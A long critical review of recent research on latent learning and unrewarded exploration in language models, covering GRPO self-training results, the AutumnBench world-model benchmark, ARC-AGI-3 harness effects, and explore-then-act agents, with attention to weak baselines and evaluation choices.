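Tolman's late-fed rats ran an empty maze for days before they found food in it. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a similar schedule for language models, training a model first on its own unchecked answers and then with a reward for correct ones. Scores usually rise in the first phase, and after both phases they tend to be slightly higher than those of models trained with reward throughout. Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show latent learning. The results are better evidence about self-training than about latent learning, because the model can learn little in the first phase that it could need later.

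### Treating every answer as a success

Both phases use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a model called DeepSeekMath. With reward, GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (four in the mathematics experiments).
2. A program gives each answer a reward, which is 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise.
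3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is its distance from the group's average reward in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If only one of the four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and that of each of the other three is about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

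Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

and averages this over the tokens of each answer. The clipping removes any incentive to move ρ further than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. A separate penalty grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before training.

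In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set the advantage A to 1 for every answer, reasoning that answers without rewards should all count equally. The expression becomes min(ρ, 1 + ε), so training raises the probability of whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. But in ordinary GRPO, equal rewards produce an advantage of 0. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave every answer a reward of 0 in *Spurious Rewards*, and the model did not change. Their setup is closer to Blodgett's empty box, while an advantage of 1 is more like feeding the rat after every turn, including the turns into blind alleys.

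Pushing up everything largely cancels out, since the probabilities must still add up to 1. The length of the answers is an exception. Suppose a model is equally likely to write an answer of 100 tokens or one of 1,000. Because the formula averages over tokens, each token of the short answer gets ten times the weight, and the short answer becomes more likely. For the first update on a batch of answers, this can be written exactly:

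average of (1/|o|) ∇ log π(o) = ∇ (average of 1/|o|)

Here |o| is the length of answer o, π(o) is its probability, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights. The right-hand side is the direction training would follow if the reward were 1/|o|. So if the code matches the published formula, the unrewarded phase implicitly rewards short answers. This could raise scores if the untrained models often reached the limit of 3,072 tokens without giving a result. Xiong and colleagues do not report answer lengths, which would show whether this happened.

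### Small gains in mathematics

The mathematics experiments tested three Llama and three Qwen models on six benchmarks, from school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems. The table gives each model's average score over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Reward throughout | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
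| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Training in two phases scored higher than training with reward throughout for all six models, but by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. Two of the benchmarks are also very small. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so one more correct AIME24 answer adds 3.3 points on that benchmark and almost 0.6 to the overall average. The largest advantage, 3.1 points for the smallest Qwen model, comes mostly from three more correct answers on AIME24 and two more on AMC23. The mean advantage across the six models is 1.4 points on all the benchmarks but only 0.5 on the four larger ones, where Llama 3B scored 2.5 points lower with two phases.

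Xiong and colleagues also report the best average that each model reached, so they used the test scores to choose which point in training to report. Scores fluctuate during training, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high score by luck. They list 500 steps for both kinds of training but do not give the total for the two-phase models. If those models had 500 steps of each kind, they trained for twice as long as the models they beat. Without repeated runs or error bars, an advantage of half a point is not good evidence that the order of training matters.

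### A low starting score

The rise from 9.4 to 22.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is too large to be explained by a few lucky problems. More than half of it comes from GSM8K, where the score went from 23.0 to 64.4. But the starting score looks wrong. The smaller Llama 3B began at 45.6 on the same benchmark. On MATH-500, Xiong and colleagues measured the 8B model at 18.6 before training, while Shao and colleagues measured it at 36.8. The unrewarded phase raised the score to 26.8, still ten points below Shao and colleagues' starting score.

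The format of the answers may explain much of this. A marking program has to find the final result in the text, so a model gets no credit for putting the right number in an unexpected place. The training prompts for the Qwen models asked for the result in a box, while those for the Llama models set no format. The unrewarded phase might have made Llama's answers easier to mark, perhaps by shortening them, without improving its mathematics.

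In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most had understated the models' scores before this training. In several cases, the model's score before training, when properly evaluated, was higher than the score the paper reported after training. One reader replied that a proper evaluation might raise both scores by the same amount. The three researchers agreed that re-evaluating all the models would be ideal, but as far as they knew, nobody had released the trained ones.

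The reader's objection also applies to Llama's score of 22.3, which a better evaluation might raise. Xiong and colleagues could settle this by scoring the model before and after the unrewarded phase with a prompt that states the answer format, and by counting the answers the marking program failed to find.

### Clicking and typing on screens

In a second set of experiments, two Qwen models that accept images received a screenshot and an instruction and chose an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing a word. When there was a reward, a fifth of it depended on correct formatting and the rest on the right action, position and text. The table shows results on four benchmarks. The ScreenSpot scores are for locating the right item, and the others are the percentage of steps performed correctly.

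| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Reward throughout | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 3B | 62.2 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| ScreenSpot | 7B | 78.4 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| GUIAct-Web | 3B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 87.1 |
| GUIAct-Web | 7B | 84.2 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| AndroidControl-High | 3B | 38.6 | 49.1 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| AndroidControl-High | 7B | 56.9 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
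| GUI-Odyssey | 3B | 27.3 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
| GUI-Odyssey | 7B | 34.5 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 41.4 |

The smaller model gained a lot from the unrewarded phase, but the larger one got slightly worse on all four benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues suggest that weaker models have less stable policies, which exploratory updates can change more easily. That may be right, but it doesn't require the model to have learned anything about screens. Some of the smaller model's gain probably came from naming actions correctly. On GUI-Odyssey, its action type matched the reference on 38.3% of steps before training and 67.3% after the unrewarded phase, while the share of fully correct steps rose by only four percentage points.

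On GUIAct-Web, training the larger model with reward throughout lowered its score by eight points. Training it first without reward and then with reward lowered its score by about one point. The phase without reward seems to have limited the damage done by the phase with reward, which is useful but has no parallel in the rat experiments.

The paper has no ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. Repeating the unrewarded phase without clipping, or without averaging over length, would show what produces the gains. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be specific to GRPO and that they tested only small models.

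### What the proofs assume

Xiong and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why scores rise without reward, one for tasks with a few possible actions and one for free text. Both theorems compare the model that writes the answers with the reference model. They assume that wherever one token is better than another, the writing model has already raised the better token's probability by at least as large a factor as the worse token's, so any change so far must have favored the better token.

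Under this assumption, they prove that the updated model is at least as good as the reference. The updated probability of each token is

min((1 + ε) × writing model's probability, τ × reference model's probability)

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. When training starts, the writing model and the reference are normally the same. The formula then gives τ = 1 and returns the same model. The next round would start from that unchanged model, so a model that followed the formula exactly would never improve.

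The result is also discouraging once the model has moved away from the reference. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the reference gives the better one a probability of 0.6. The model writing the answers has raised this to 0.7, and ε is 0.2. The formula then gives 0.64, which is better than the reference, as the theorem guarantees, but worse than the model's 0.7 before the update. The measured gains must therefore come from something the proofs leave out. One candidate is chance variation in which answers the model writes. Another is the averaging over length, which Xiong and colleagues drop from the derivation as a constant even though answers differ in length.

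### Other models trained on unchecked answers

A model's scores sometimes rise even when training gives it no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points by rewarding answers at random, compared with 29.1 points by rewarding correct answers. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and those answers were right more often than the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers, so training had strengthened a useful behavior the model already had. When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run.

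Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler problem with two equally good options, where GRPO came to favour whichever option was more likely at the start. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping teaches the model anything. They argue that clipping makes answers less varied, which does not guarantee better ones, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama models too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) suggests that the Qwen model may also have been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. The review leaves the question open.

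Strengthened habits could plausibly explain Xiong and colleagues' Qwen results, but they are a less convincing explanation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model had the largest gain in Xiong and colleagues' unrewarded phase, yet it did not improve with random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. A problem with format or length seems a more likely explanation for its gain.

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can benefit from training on its own unchecked work. The researchers had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions, whether or not they worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on a test of newer problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 12.7% to 16.2%.

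The training text differed slightly from what the models would normally write because the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, and excluded unlikely tokens. They think this difference is why the method works. At some points in a program only one continuation makes sense, and at others several approaches are reasonable. One temperature can't suit both, but training can make the model more decisive at the first kind of point while leaving it flexible at the second. To check whether better settings alone could achieve the same thing, they tried the Qwen model without this training at many temperatures. Its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

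Even here, the model learned to make better use of what it knew. New information about which programs are correct has to come from a check outside the model. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trains a model only on programs that pass an execution check. The model's gains accumulate over successive rounds and are larger when the check lets fewer bad programs through.

### A question is already a goal

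Blodgett's rats did not know that food would appear at the end of the maze, whereas in both phases Xiong and colleagues' models practise answering the kind of question they will later face in the test. The unrewarded phase lacks only the marking. The mathematics experiments also have no environment to learn about. The model sees questions and its own answers, which can contain only what it could already produce. The screenshots do show something new, but the model proposes an action without finding out what the action would have done.

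Pretraining could partly count as the real exposure phase, since the model read a great deal of mathematics without any reward for solving problems, and later training may reveal what it learned. But pretraining text includes many worked solutions, and predicting them is practice at the later task. Counting pretraining as exposure also wouldn't support the claim about unrewarded exploration, because the models trained with reward throughout had the same pretraining.

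A simple first control would give one group of models its unrewarded phase on unrelated questions, such as geography, and then train all the groups on mathematics with reward for the same number of steps. If the geography group did just as well, that would mean the first phase had improved general habits of answering. Xiong and colleagues should also plot the scores over the first few rewarded steps, because the best scores from the whole of training can't show whether the models caught up as quickly as the late-fed rats, which needed only one rewarded run.

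Even a clear lead over the geography group could come from practice at mathematics. A latent learning test has to expose the model to a fact it could not otherwise know. Researchers could build an unfamiliar app, let a model click through its menus without instructions, and then ask it to change a setting it had seen. Another model would first explore a different app for the same length of time, and both would make their first attempt at the task before any rewarded training. The researchers would also have to change what the model learns from, because GRPO adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens a model writes. Even with every advantage set to 1, GRPO would reinforce the clicks without teaching the model to predict the screens that followed them.

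## AutumnBench: exploration without reward, then a test in an altered environment

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), people and language models explore small grid worlds without reward, stop when they choose, and then face a task that depends on how the world works. People scored 90.2%, while the best of five models from 2025 scored 27.5%. The real gap was probably smaller, because the human figure comes from the better attempts at each problem. Newer models have improved very quickly at a similar game.

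### From exploration to score

Warrier and colleagues call their general procedure WorldTest and their set of grid worlds AutumnBench. A test runs as follows:

1. The agent learns what type of test is coming, which actions it will have and how the scoring works, but not the particular question.
2. It explores the environment without reward, and can reset it to its starting state at any time.
3. It decides when to stop exploring and begin the test.
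4. The experimenter derives a challenge environment from the original, for example by changing a rule, hiding part of the view or adding a goal.
5. The agent acts in the challenge environment, and its score depends only on what it does there.

AutumnBench scores only behaviour, so people and programs can take the same test, however they store what they know. The altered environment also lets the experimenter test the agent on things it may never have seen, such as what would happen under a different rule. In the benchmark of simulated walkers and robot arms, by contrast, agents received their tasks in the same environment they had explored.

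AutumnBench has 43 environments, most on a 16-by-16 grid. Some resemble Atari games or board games, and others imitate activities such as growing plants or building sandcastles. In 17 of the 43 environments, the same action can have different results. The agent can press an arrow key, click a square or wait for one step.

One example environment is a treasure hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Three treasures lie on the grid, and at least one is hidden. The arrow keys move a grey probe. A blue bar along the top grows longer as the probe gets farther from the nearest treasure, although its length also varies at random by up to one square. Clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it. Each AutumnBench environment comes with three tasks, and for the treasure hunt they might look like this:

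| Task | What the agent has to do | In the treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watch a recording in which a mask covers part of the later frames, then choose the missing piece of the last frame from six options | The probe moves next to a visible treasure while a mask covers the bar, and only one option shows a short enough bar |
| Change detection | Play until one of the rules changes, then pick the first frame that shows the change | The bar starts to grow as the probe approaches a treasure |
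| Planning | Make part of the grid match a picture, without resetting | The picture shows a gold square where there is now a black one, with the probe beside it |

Only the change-detection task alters the environment's rules. The planning task uses the original environment without the reset button, and masked-frame prediction uses a recording from it.

### Scores close to those of guessing

Each model had one attempt at each of the 129 problems. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, to check whether the benchmark was still hard for newer models. The table gives scores in percent. The last row shows the chance of guessing the right option in masked-frame prediction and, for planning, how often an agent reached the goal by acting at random for up to 1,000 steps.

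| | Change detection | Masked-frame prediction | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 22.2 | 27.9 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3 | 25.6 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7 | 19.5 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Random | – | 16.7 | 39.9 | – |

None of the 2025 models did as well at planning as the random agent, which always reached the goal in nine environments. Reaching the goal is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the rules. The random agent took 679 steps on average, though, and the models may have stopped much earlier, so the result doesn't show that random action is a good method.

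The scores for change detection are even less impressive than they look. If the rule changes at step t* and the agent picks a later step t, its score is

1.377 / (1 − (t/t*)e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

An agent that picks step 40 when the change came at step 20 scores 0.71, and even an extremely late answer scores about 0.2. The random agent set off the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of runs on average. If it had then picked the last frame, it would have scored at least about 16%, more than three of the five 2025 models. Opus 4.6 was no better than o3 at this task, and all its improvement came from the other two tasks. In 12 environments, no model scored above zero on any task.

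Warrier and colleagues also tested whether more computing power helps by ordering the five original models by cost per problem. Scores rose with cost in 25 environments but not in the other 18, which were mostly very easy or very hard. They take this as a sign of limits that more computing can't overcome. But they compared different models from four companies, and the direct test would be to give one model more or less time to think. Each model's score in an environment is also based on only three attempts, one per task, so one lucky guess can change how the models rank.

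### Twenty people and one attempt

The 517 participants, recruited online, each worked on five problems of the same type, which gave every problem 20 attempts. The human score for a problem is the 80th percentile of its attempts. Warrier and colleagues chose that percentile to represent an average person who was paying attention, since online participants vary a lot in effort.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the choice makes a large difference. A problem counts as fully solved if about five of the 20 people solved it. If every participant had a 35% chance on every problem, the human score would be about 88%, because at least five of the 20 would succeed on about that share of the problems. The participants probably did much better than that, but we can't tell how much better from the published score of 90.2%. A model's score would also rise if it had 20 attempts at each problem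 and was scored in the same way. The simplest fix would be to publish the average human score next to the percentile.

The format may also have favoured people, who saw coloured squares on a screen, while the models received each grid as lists of colour names.

The wording of the prompt affected the models' scores. In a check on eight environments, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version that another Claude tool had tried to improve. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 changed much less. The check used one attempt at each of about two dozen problems, so some of Claude's drop is probably luck, and small gaps between models in the main table mean little. No prompt brought any of the three models close to the human score.

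### Resets as experiments

Warrier and colleagues suspect that people use the reset button to run experiments. Someone who wants to know what a click does can reset, repeat the same moves with one difference, and compare the results. People reset at least once in every environment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. The other models had fewer environments without a reset, and o3 had only three.

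The researchers also counted how many different actions each agent tried, treating each clicked square as a separate action. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but less than 7% combined for every model. The comparison is unfair for waiting, because the human interface ran the environment at 3 to 8 frames a second and counted doing nothing as waiting, even when people had stopped to think. The models had unlimited time between steps and had to choose to wait.

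The same difference could distort the main evidence that people's resets were systematic. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before each reset with those just after it and measured how much the two sequences overlapped. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. But they counted waiting as an action, and long runs of automatic waits would make almost any two stretches of play look similar. Repeating the analysis without the waits would show how much of the overlap comes from people repeating a deliberate test. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that resets cause higher scores. Instructing the models to use resets would be one way to test this.

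An agent could also fail because it never encountered the rule it needed. To check this, Warrier and colleagues measured the share of each environment's rules that an agent triggered while exploring. People triggered 92.5%, and the models between 69.3% (Qwen) and 82.5% (Claude 4 Sonnet). Models tended to score higher in environments where they had triggered more of the rules, but the correlations were at most 0.40, or about 16% of the variation in a model's scores. Incomplete exploration seems to be only part of the problem, although seeing a rule take effect once may not be enough to work out what it is.

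Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one environment show how exploration can mislead. The grid was black except for one blue square. Claude pressed the arrow keys and concluded that the left key moved the square right and the other three moved it left. But objects in this environment move by themselves, and Claude's notes don't mention waiting to see whether the square would move without a key press. In the test recording, the square moved without any input. Claude attributed this first to gravity, then to an oscillation, and then to an upward drift.

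Warrier and colleagues cite this case as evidence that models stick to the rules they have learned even when they notice a contradiction. It seems better evidence of poor experimenting, because Claude changed its explanation repeatedly during the test, and waiting a few times during exploration could have ruled out the original mistake.

### Reasoning lost between moves

Every request to a model included the full history of what it had seen and done. On average, this history took up between 1.3% (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 23.3% (o3) of the model's maximum input. The models therefore still had all their observations when they failed, and Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and updated their beliefs.

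The history left out the hidden reasoning that a model produced before each move. Unless the model saved its conclusions in a scratchpad, it had to work them out again. The prompt also told the models, incorrectly, that they could see only the most recent states.

Results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that details like these can matter a lot. The benchmark, launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games in which the agent must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

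| Model | When | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | About three times as high, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, and the Opus 5 figure from the foundation's July results. The Decoder reported Sol's 7.8%, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's own test. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that TNW's own launch coverage also made this comparison. On the Standard harness, scores still rose sharply,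 from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Scores have continued to rise since then. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% on the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the same harness and 97.5% with a provider adapter.

It is hard to say how much a better harness would have helped on AutumnBench. Models tested there kept their full history of observations, so they lost less between moves than a model on ARC Prize's Standard harness. Hidden reasoning may not account for most of the gain on ARC-AGI-3. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% without it, so the way the adapter preserved the conversation probably helped too.

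The two benchmarks also measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% on AutumnBench but only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, whose scoring takes into account how many actions an agent needs. Every ARC-AGI-3 game is deterministic, so none has anything like the blue square's random movements. Agents also look for a goal from the start, so ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test latent learning.

Even so, the ARC-AGI-3 results make it risky to generalize from AutumnBench to current models. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. A model that explored as inefficiently as the 2025 models did on AutumnBench could hardly have done that. The models of late 2026 would very likely beat Opus 4.6 on AutumnBench too, but Opus 4.6 is the latest model with published results.

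### Knowing what kind of test is coming

AutumnBench gives no reward during exploration, but the prompt instructs the agent to work out the underlying rules and describes the type of test ahead. A model preparing for a planning task is told that it will have to reach a target pattern without resetting, so it can practise making patterns. AutumnBench therefore tests deliberate preparation, whereas Blodgett's rats learned about the maze incidentally.

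Success on AutumnBench is weaker evidence of latent learning because the agent has been told to learn what it will need. Failure is more informative than it would be in a test of incidental learning, since the models did badly even though they knew what to study. To test incidental learning, the experimenter could give the agent an unrelated task in the environment and mention the test only afterwards.

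AutumnBench also lacks a control group that skips the exploration phase. An agent can learn some of the rules during the test, from the uncovered frames of the recording or by trying out actions in the planning task. Sending the same models straight to the test would show how much exploration helps them.

Knowing the rules may not be enough for a high score. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with direct access to each environment's program, and it did worse than people on all three tasks. It searched at most ten moves ahead on the planning task and acted at random on the change-detection task. A language model could similarly learn the rules and then fail because it plans badly. Giving the models a written description of the rules would help test for this. If they still failed, their low scores would be weak evidence of what they had learned by exploring.

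## Language-model agents that explore before they receive a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether exploring first helps language-model agents with ordinary tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it on a coffee machine. One agent explored without a task and wrote notes, and a second agent read the notes and attempted the task. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5, the best explorer, helped, but notes from the weaker explorers did not. Even with Opus 4.5's notes, the second agent failed most of its tasks.

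### Coverage and notes

The experiment uses three text games, in which the agent types a command and reads the result. ALFWorld is a simulated household. In ScienceWorld, the agent does science experiments, such as melting a substance. In TextCraft, it gathers materials and crafts items from recipes it has to discover.

The prompt gives no task. It instructs the agent to explore systematically, trust its observations over its expectations, and write down how actions work and where information is. The agent can take up to 100 steps but may stop earlier. Ye and colleagues call the full procedure, exploration followed by a task, Explore-then-Act.

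Exploration checkpoint coverage measures the share of an environment's listed places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovered. The list comes from the game's own program, and a program calculates coverage by matching the game's text against the list. Suppose a small house has ten checkpoints: two rooms, five objects and three actions (opening a drawer, picking up a book and switching on a lamp). An agent that enters one room, examines three objects there and picks up the book has covered 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 checkpoints, or 50%.

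Ye and colleagues compared explorers by giving each one's notes to the same agent, Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights. Without notes, Qwen3-4B completed 30.9% of the tasks in ALFWorld, 5.2% in ScienceWorld and 34.1% in TextCraft. The table gives each explorer's average number of steps, its coverage, and the change its notes made to Qwen3-4B's success rate. Each cell lists the figures for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, in that order.

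| Explorer | Steps | Coverage (%) | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 / 63.4 / 50.8 | 19.3 / 32.1 / 15.2 | −0.3 / −0.6 / −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 11.8 / 7.4 / 8.7 | 11.2 / 15.4 / 11.3 | −1.3 / −0.3 / −2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 87.8 / 21.9 | 35.5 / 29.3 / 20.6 | −2.2 / −0.9 / −3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 35.5 / 43.4 / 14.5 | 32.8 / 12.9 / 10.8 | −0.5 / −1.7 / −0.2 |
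| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.5 / 97.5 / 65.9 | 36.8 / 33.7 / 22.1 | −1.6 / −2.1 / −1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.8 / 50.8 / 31.4 | 52.3 / 38.7 / 57.6 | +1.9 / −0.2 / +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.9 / 97.8 / 97.3 | 96.8 / 89.3 / 82.5 | +6.3 / +11.7 / +7.8 |

All 15 changes for the five weaker explorers are negative, which suggests that poor notes do a little harm. But most of these comparisons share one baseline score per game, so a baseline that was high by chance would make them all look worse. The differences are also small. ALFWorld has 274 test tasks, so two percentage points is five or six tasks. The three changes for Qwen2.5-7B may not come from the shared agent, because they are identical to those that Ye and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B doing the tasks itself.

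Claude's notes helped most in ScienceWorld, where they raised success from 5.2% to 16.9%. In ALFWorld, Claude found almost everything on the list, but success rose only to 37.2%. After training on tasks, Qwen3-4B reached 84.6% in ALFWorld without notes, so a lack of information about the house was probably not its main problem.

Training on tasks made both Qwen models explore less. Average coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6% for the larger model and from 28.5% to 18.8% for the smaller. The trained models usually stopped sooner, which may explain much of the drop. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once and declared itself done. An agent that has had a task in every training episode may not have learned how to respond to a prompt without one. Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen3-4B took more steps in ALFWorld after training and still covered slightly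 less. Making every agent use all 100 steps would separate the effect of stopping early from any decline in how well the agents explore.

### Rewarding exploration during training

Ye and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to explore, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each attempt with others in its group. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure in task episodes, and the agent's coverage in exploration episodes. The main version mixed five task episodes with each exploration episode. The table gives each model's average success rate, in percent, over the three games, now that it explores for itself.

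| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, task only | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, task only | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Models trained on both exploration and tasks did best. They also gained from exploring first, whereas models trained on tasks alone did not. But more than half of their advantage over task-only training was present without exploring first. For Qwen3-4B, training on both raised the score from 73.9% to 77.2% without an exploration phase, and exploring first added another 2.3 points.

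Some of the advantage comes from better habits, which are useful in any house, including one the agent has never explored. When Ye and colleagues examined failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% for the task-trained agent and 24.9% for the one trained on both. The task-trained agent never recovered from an error, while the other recovered 20.1% of the time.

The coverage reward also trains skills used in the later tasks, much as a novelty bonus can teach a simulated walker to stand. The agent earns credit for an action only if it carries it out successfully, and in TextCraft the listed actions include valid crafting recipes. Training on exploration alone therefore gave the agent practice at crafting, which helps explain why it raised Qwen3-4B's success in TextCraft from 34.1% to 70.3% even without an exploration phase before the task.

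Ye and colleagues also varied the mix of episodes for Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld.

| Task episodes : exploration episodes | Task only | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| 1 : 5 | 79.5 | 73.2 |
| 1 : 3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| 3 : 1 | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| 5 : 1 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| 10 : 1 | 87.9 | 91.0 |

The 5:1 mix did best, and its scores here also appear in the main ALFWorld results. If Ye and colleagues chose the mix by these scores, the main result for this model is slightly inflated. At 1:5, exploring first lowered success by more than six points, so training an agent to explore evidently doesn't guarantee that exploring will help it. Ye and colleagues do not explain the drop.

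The length of exploration mattered too, since Qwen3-4B did worse with notes from only ten steps of exploration than with no notes, whichever trained agent had written them. Ye and colleagues also altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent must do before it can use them, or adding similar objects as distractions. The agent trained on both exploration and tasks, and allowed to explore first, had the highest success rate and the smallest drop in success. Moving the objects is the most relevant change for latent learning, because the agent can't rely on where things usually were in training.

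### What the notes leave out

Coverage measures what an agent encountered, which may be more than it learned or wrote down. In the bedroom that the task-trained agent left at once, an agent trained on both took 49 steps and reached 87% coverage. Its notes listed objects on the bed and the dining table but only "various objects" for the two side tables, though Ye and colleagues describe the inventory as complete. The notes would not have helped if the next task had required something from a side table, even though coverage counts any object the agent found there.

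The explorer writes its notes before it knows the task, so it has to guess which details will matter. *EMBER* (2026), which concerns memory for agents with limited storage, describes the same difficulty. Researchers could measure the effect of a wrong guess by giving the second agent the full record of the exploration. If that agent then succeeded where it had failed with the notes, the explorer had encountered the necessary information but left it out of the notes.

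When a second agent does the task, the experiment tests whether the notes are useful but provides little evidence about the explorer's own memory. Even when the same model explores and does the task, it works from notes in its prompt and exploration doesn't change its weights, so the experiment tests in-context learning. Like AutumnBench, it also tests deliberate preparation, because the prompt instructs the agent to learn about its surroundings.

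The experiment still needs a control in which the agent reads notes from a different house. Those notes would explain the commands but not where the objects are. One of Ye and colleagues' examples suggests that knowing the commands matters a great deal. An agent with good notes cooled a mug and delivered it in seven steps. An agent with poor notes eventually found the mug but kept trying to cool it without going to the fridge, until it ran out of steps. It could have learned from any house's notes that it had to stand at the fridge first.

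### Having the right fact and not using it

An agent can also fail even when its input contains the fact it needs. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured how often this happens in simulated office and customer-service work. For example, a customer agrees on a partial refund in one session but tells the agent not to process it yet. In a later session the amount changes. The customer then asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and the agent has to get it from memory.

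Mishra and Mishra took the episodes in which the agent's memory system had retrieved the latest value and placed it in the prompt. A program checked whether that value appeared in the commands the agent sent to its tools. The ignore rate is the share of these episodes in which the value did not appear. With gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the agent used the value in 30 of the 55 episodes, so the ignore rate was 0.45. It was 0.53 in an earlier run with a simpler memory that searched by keyword.

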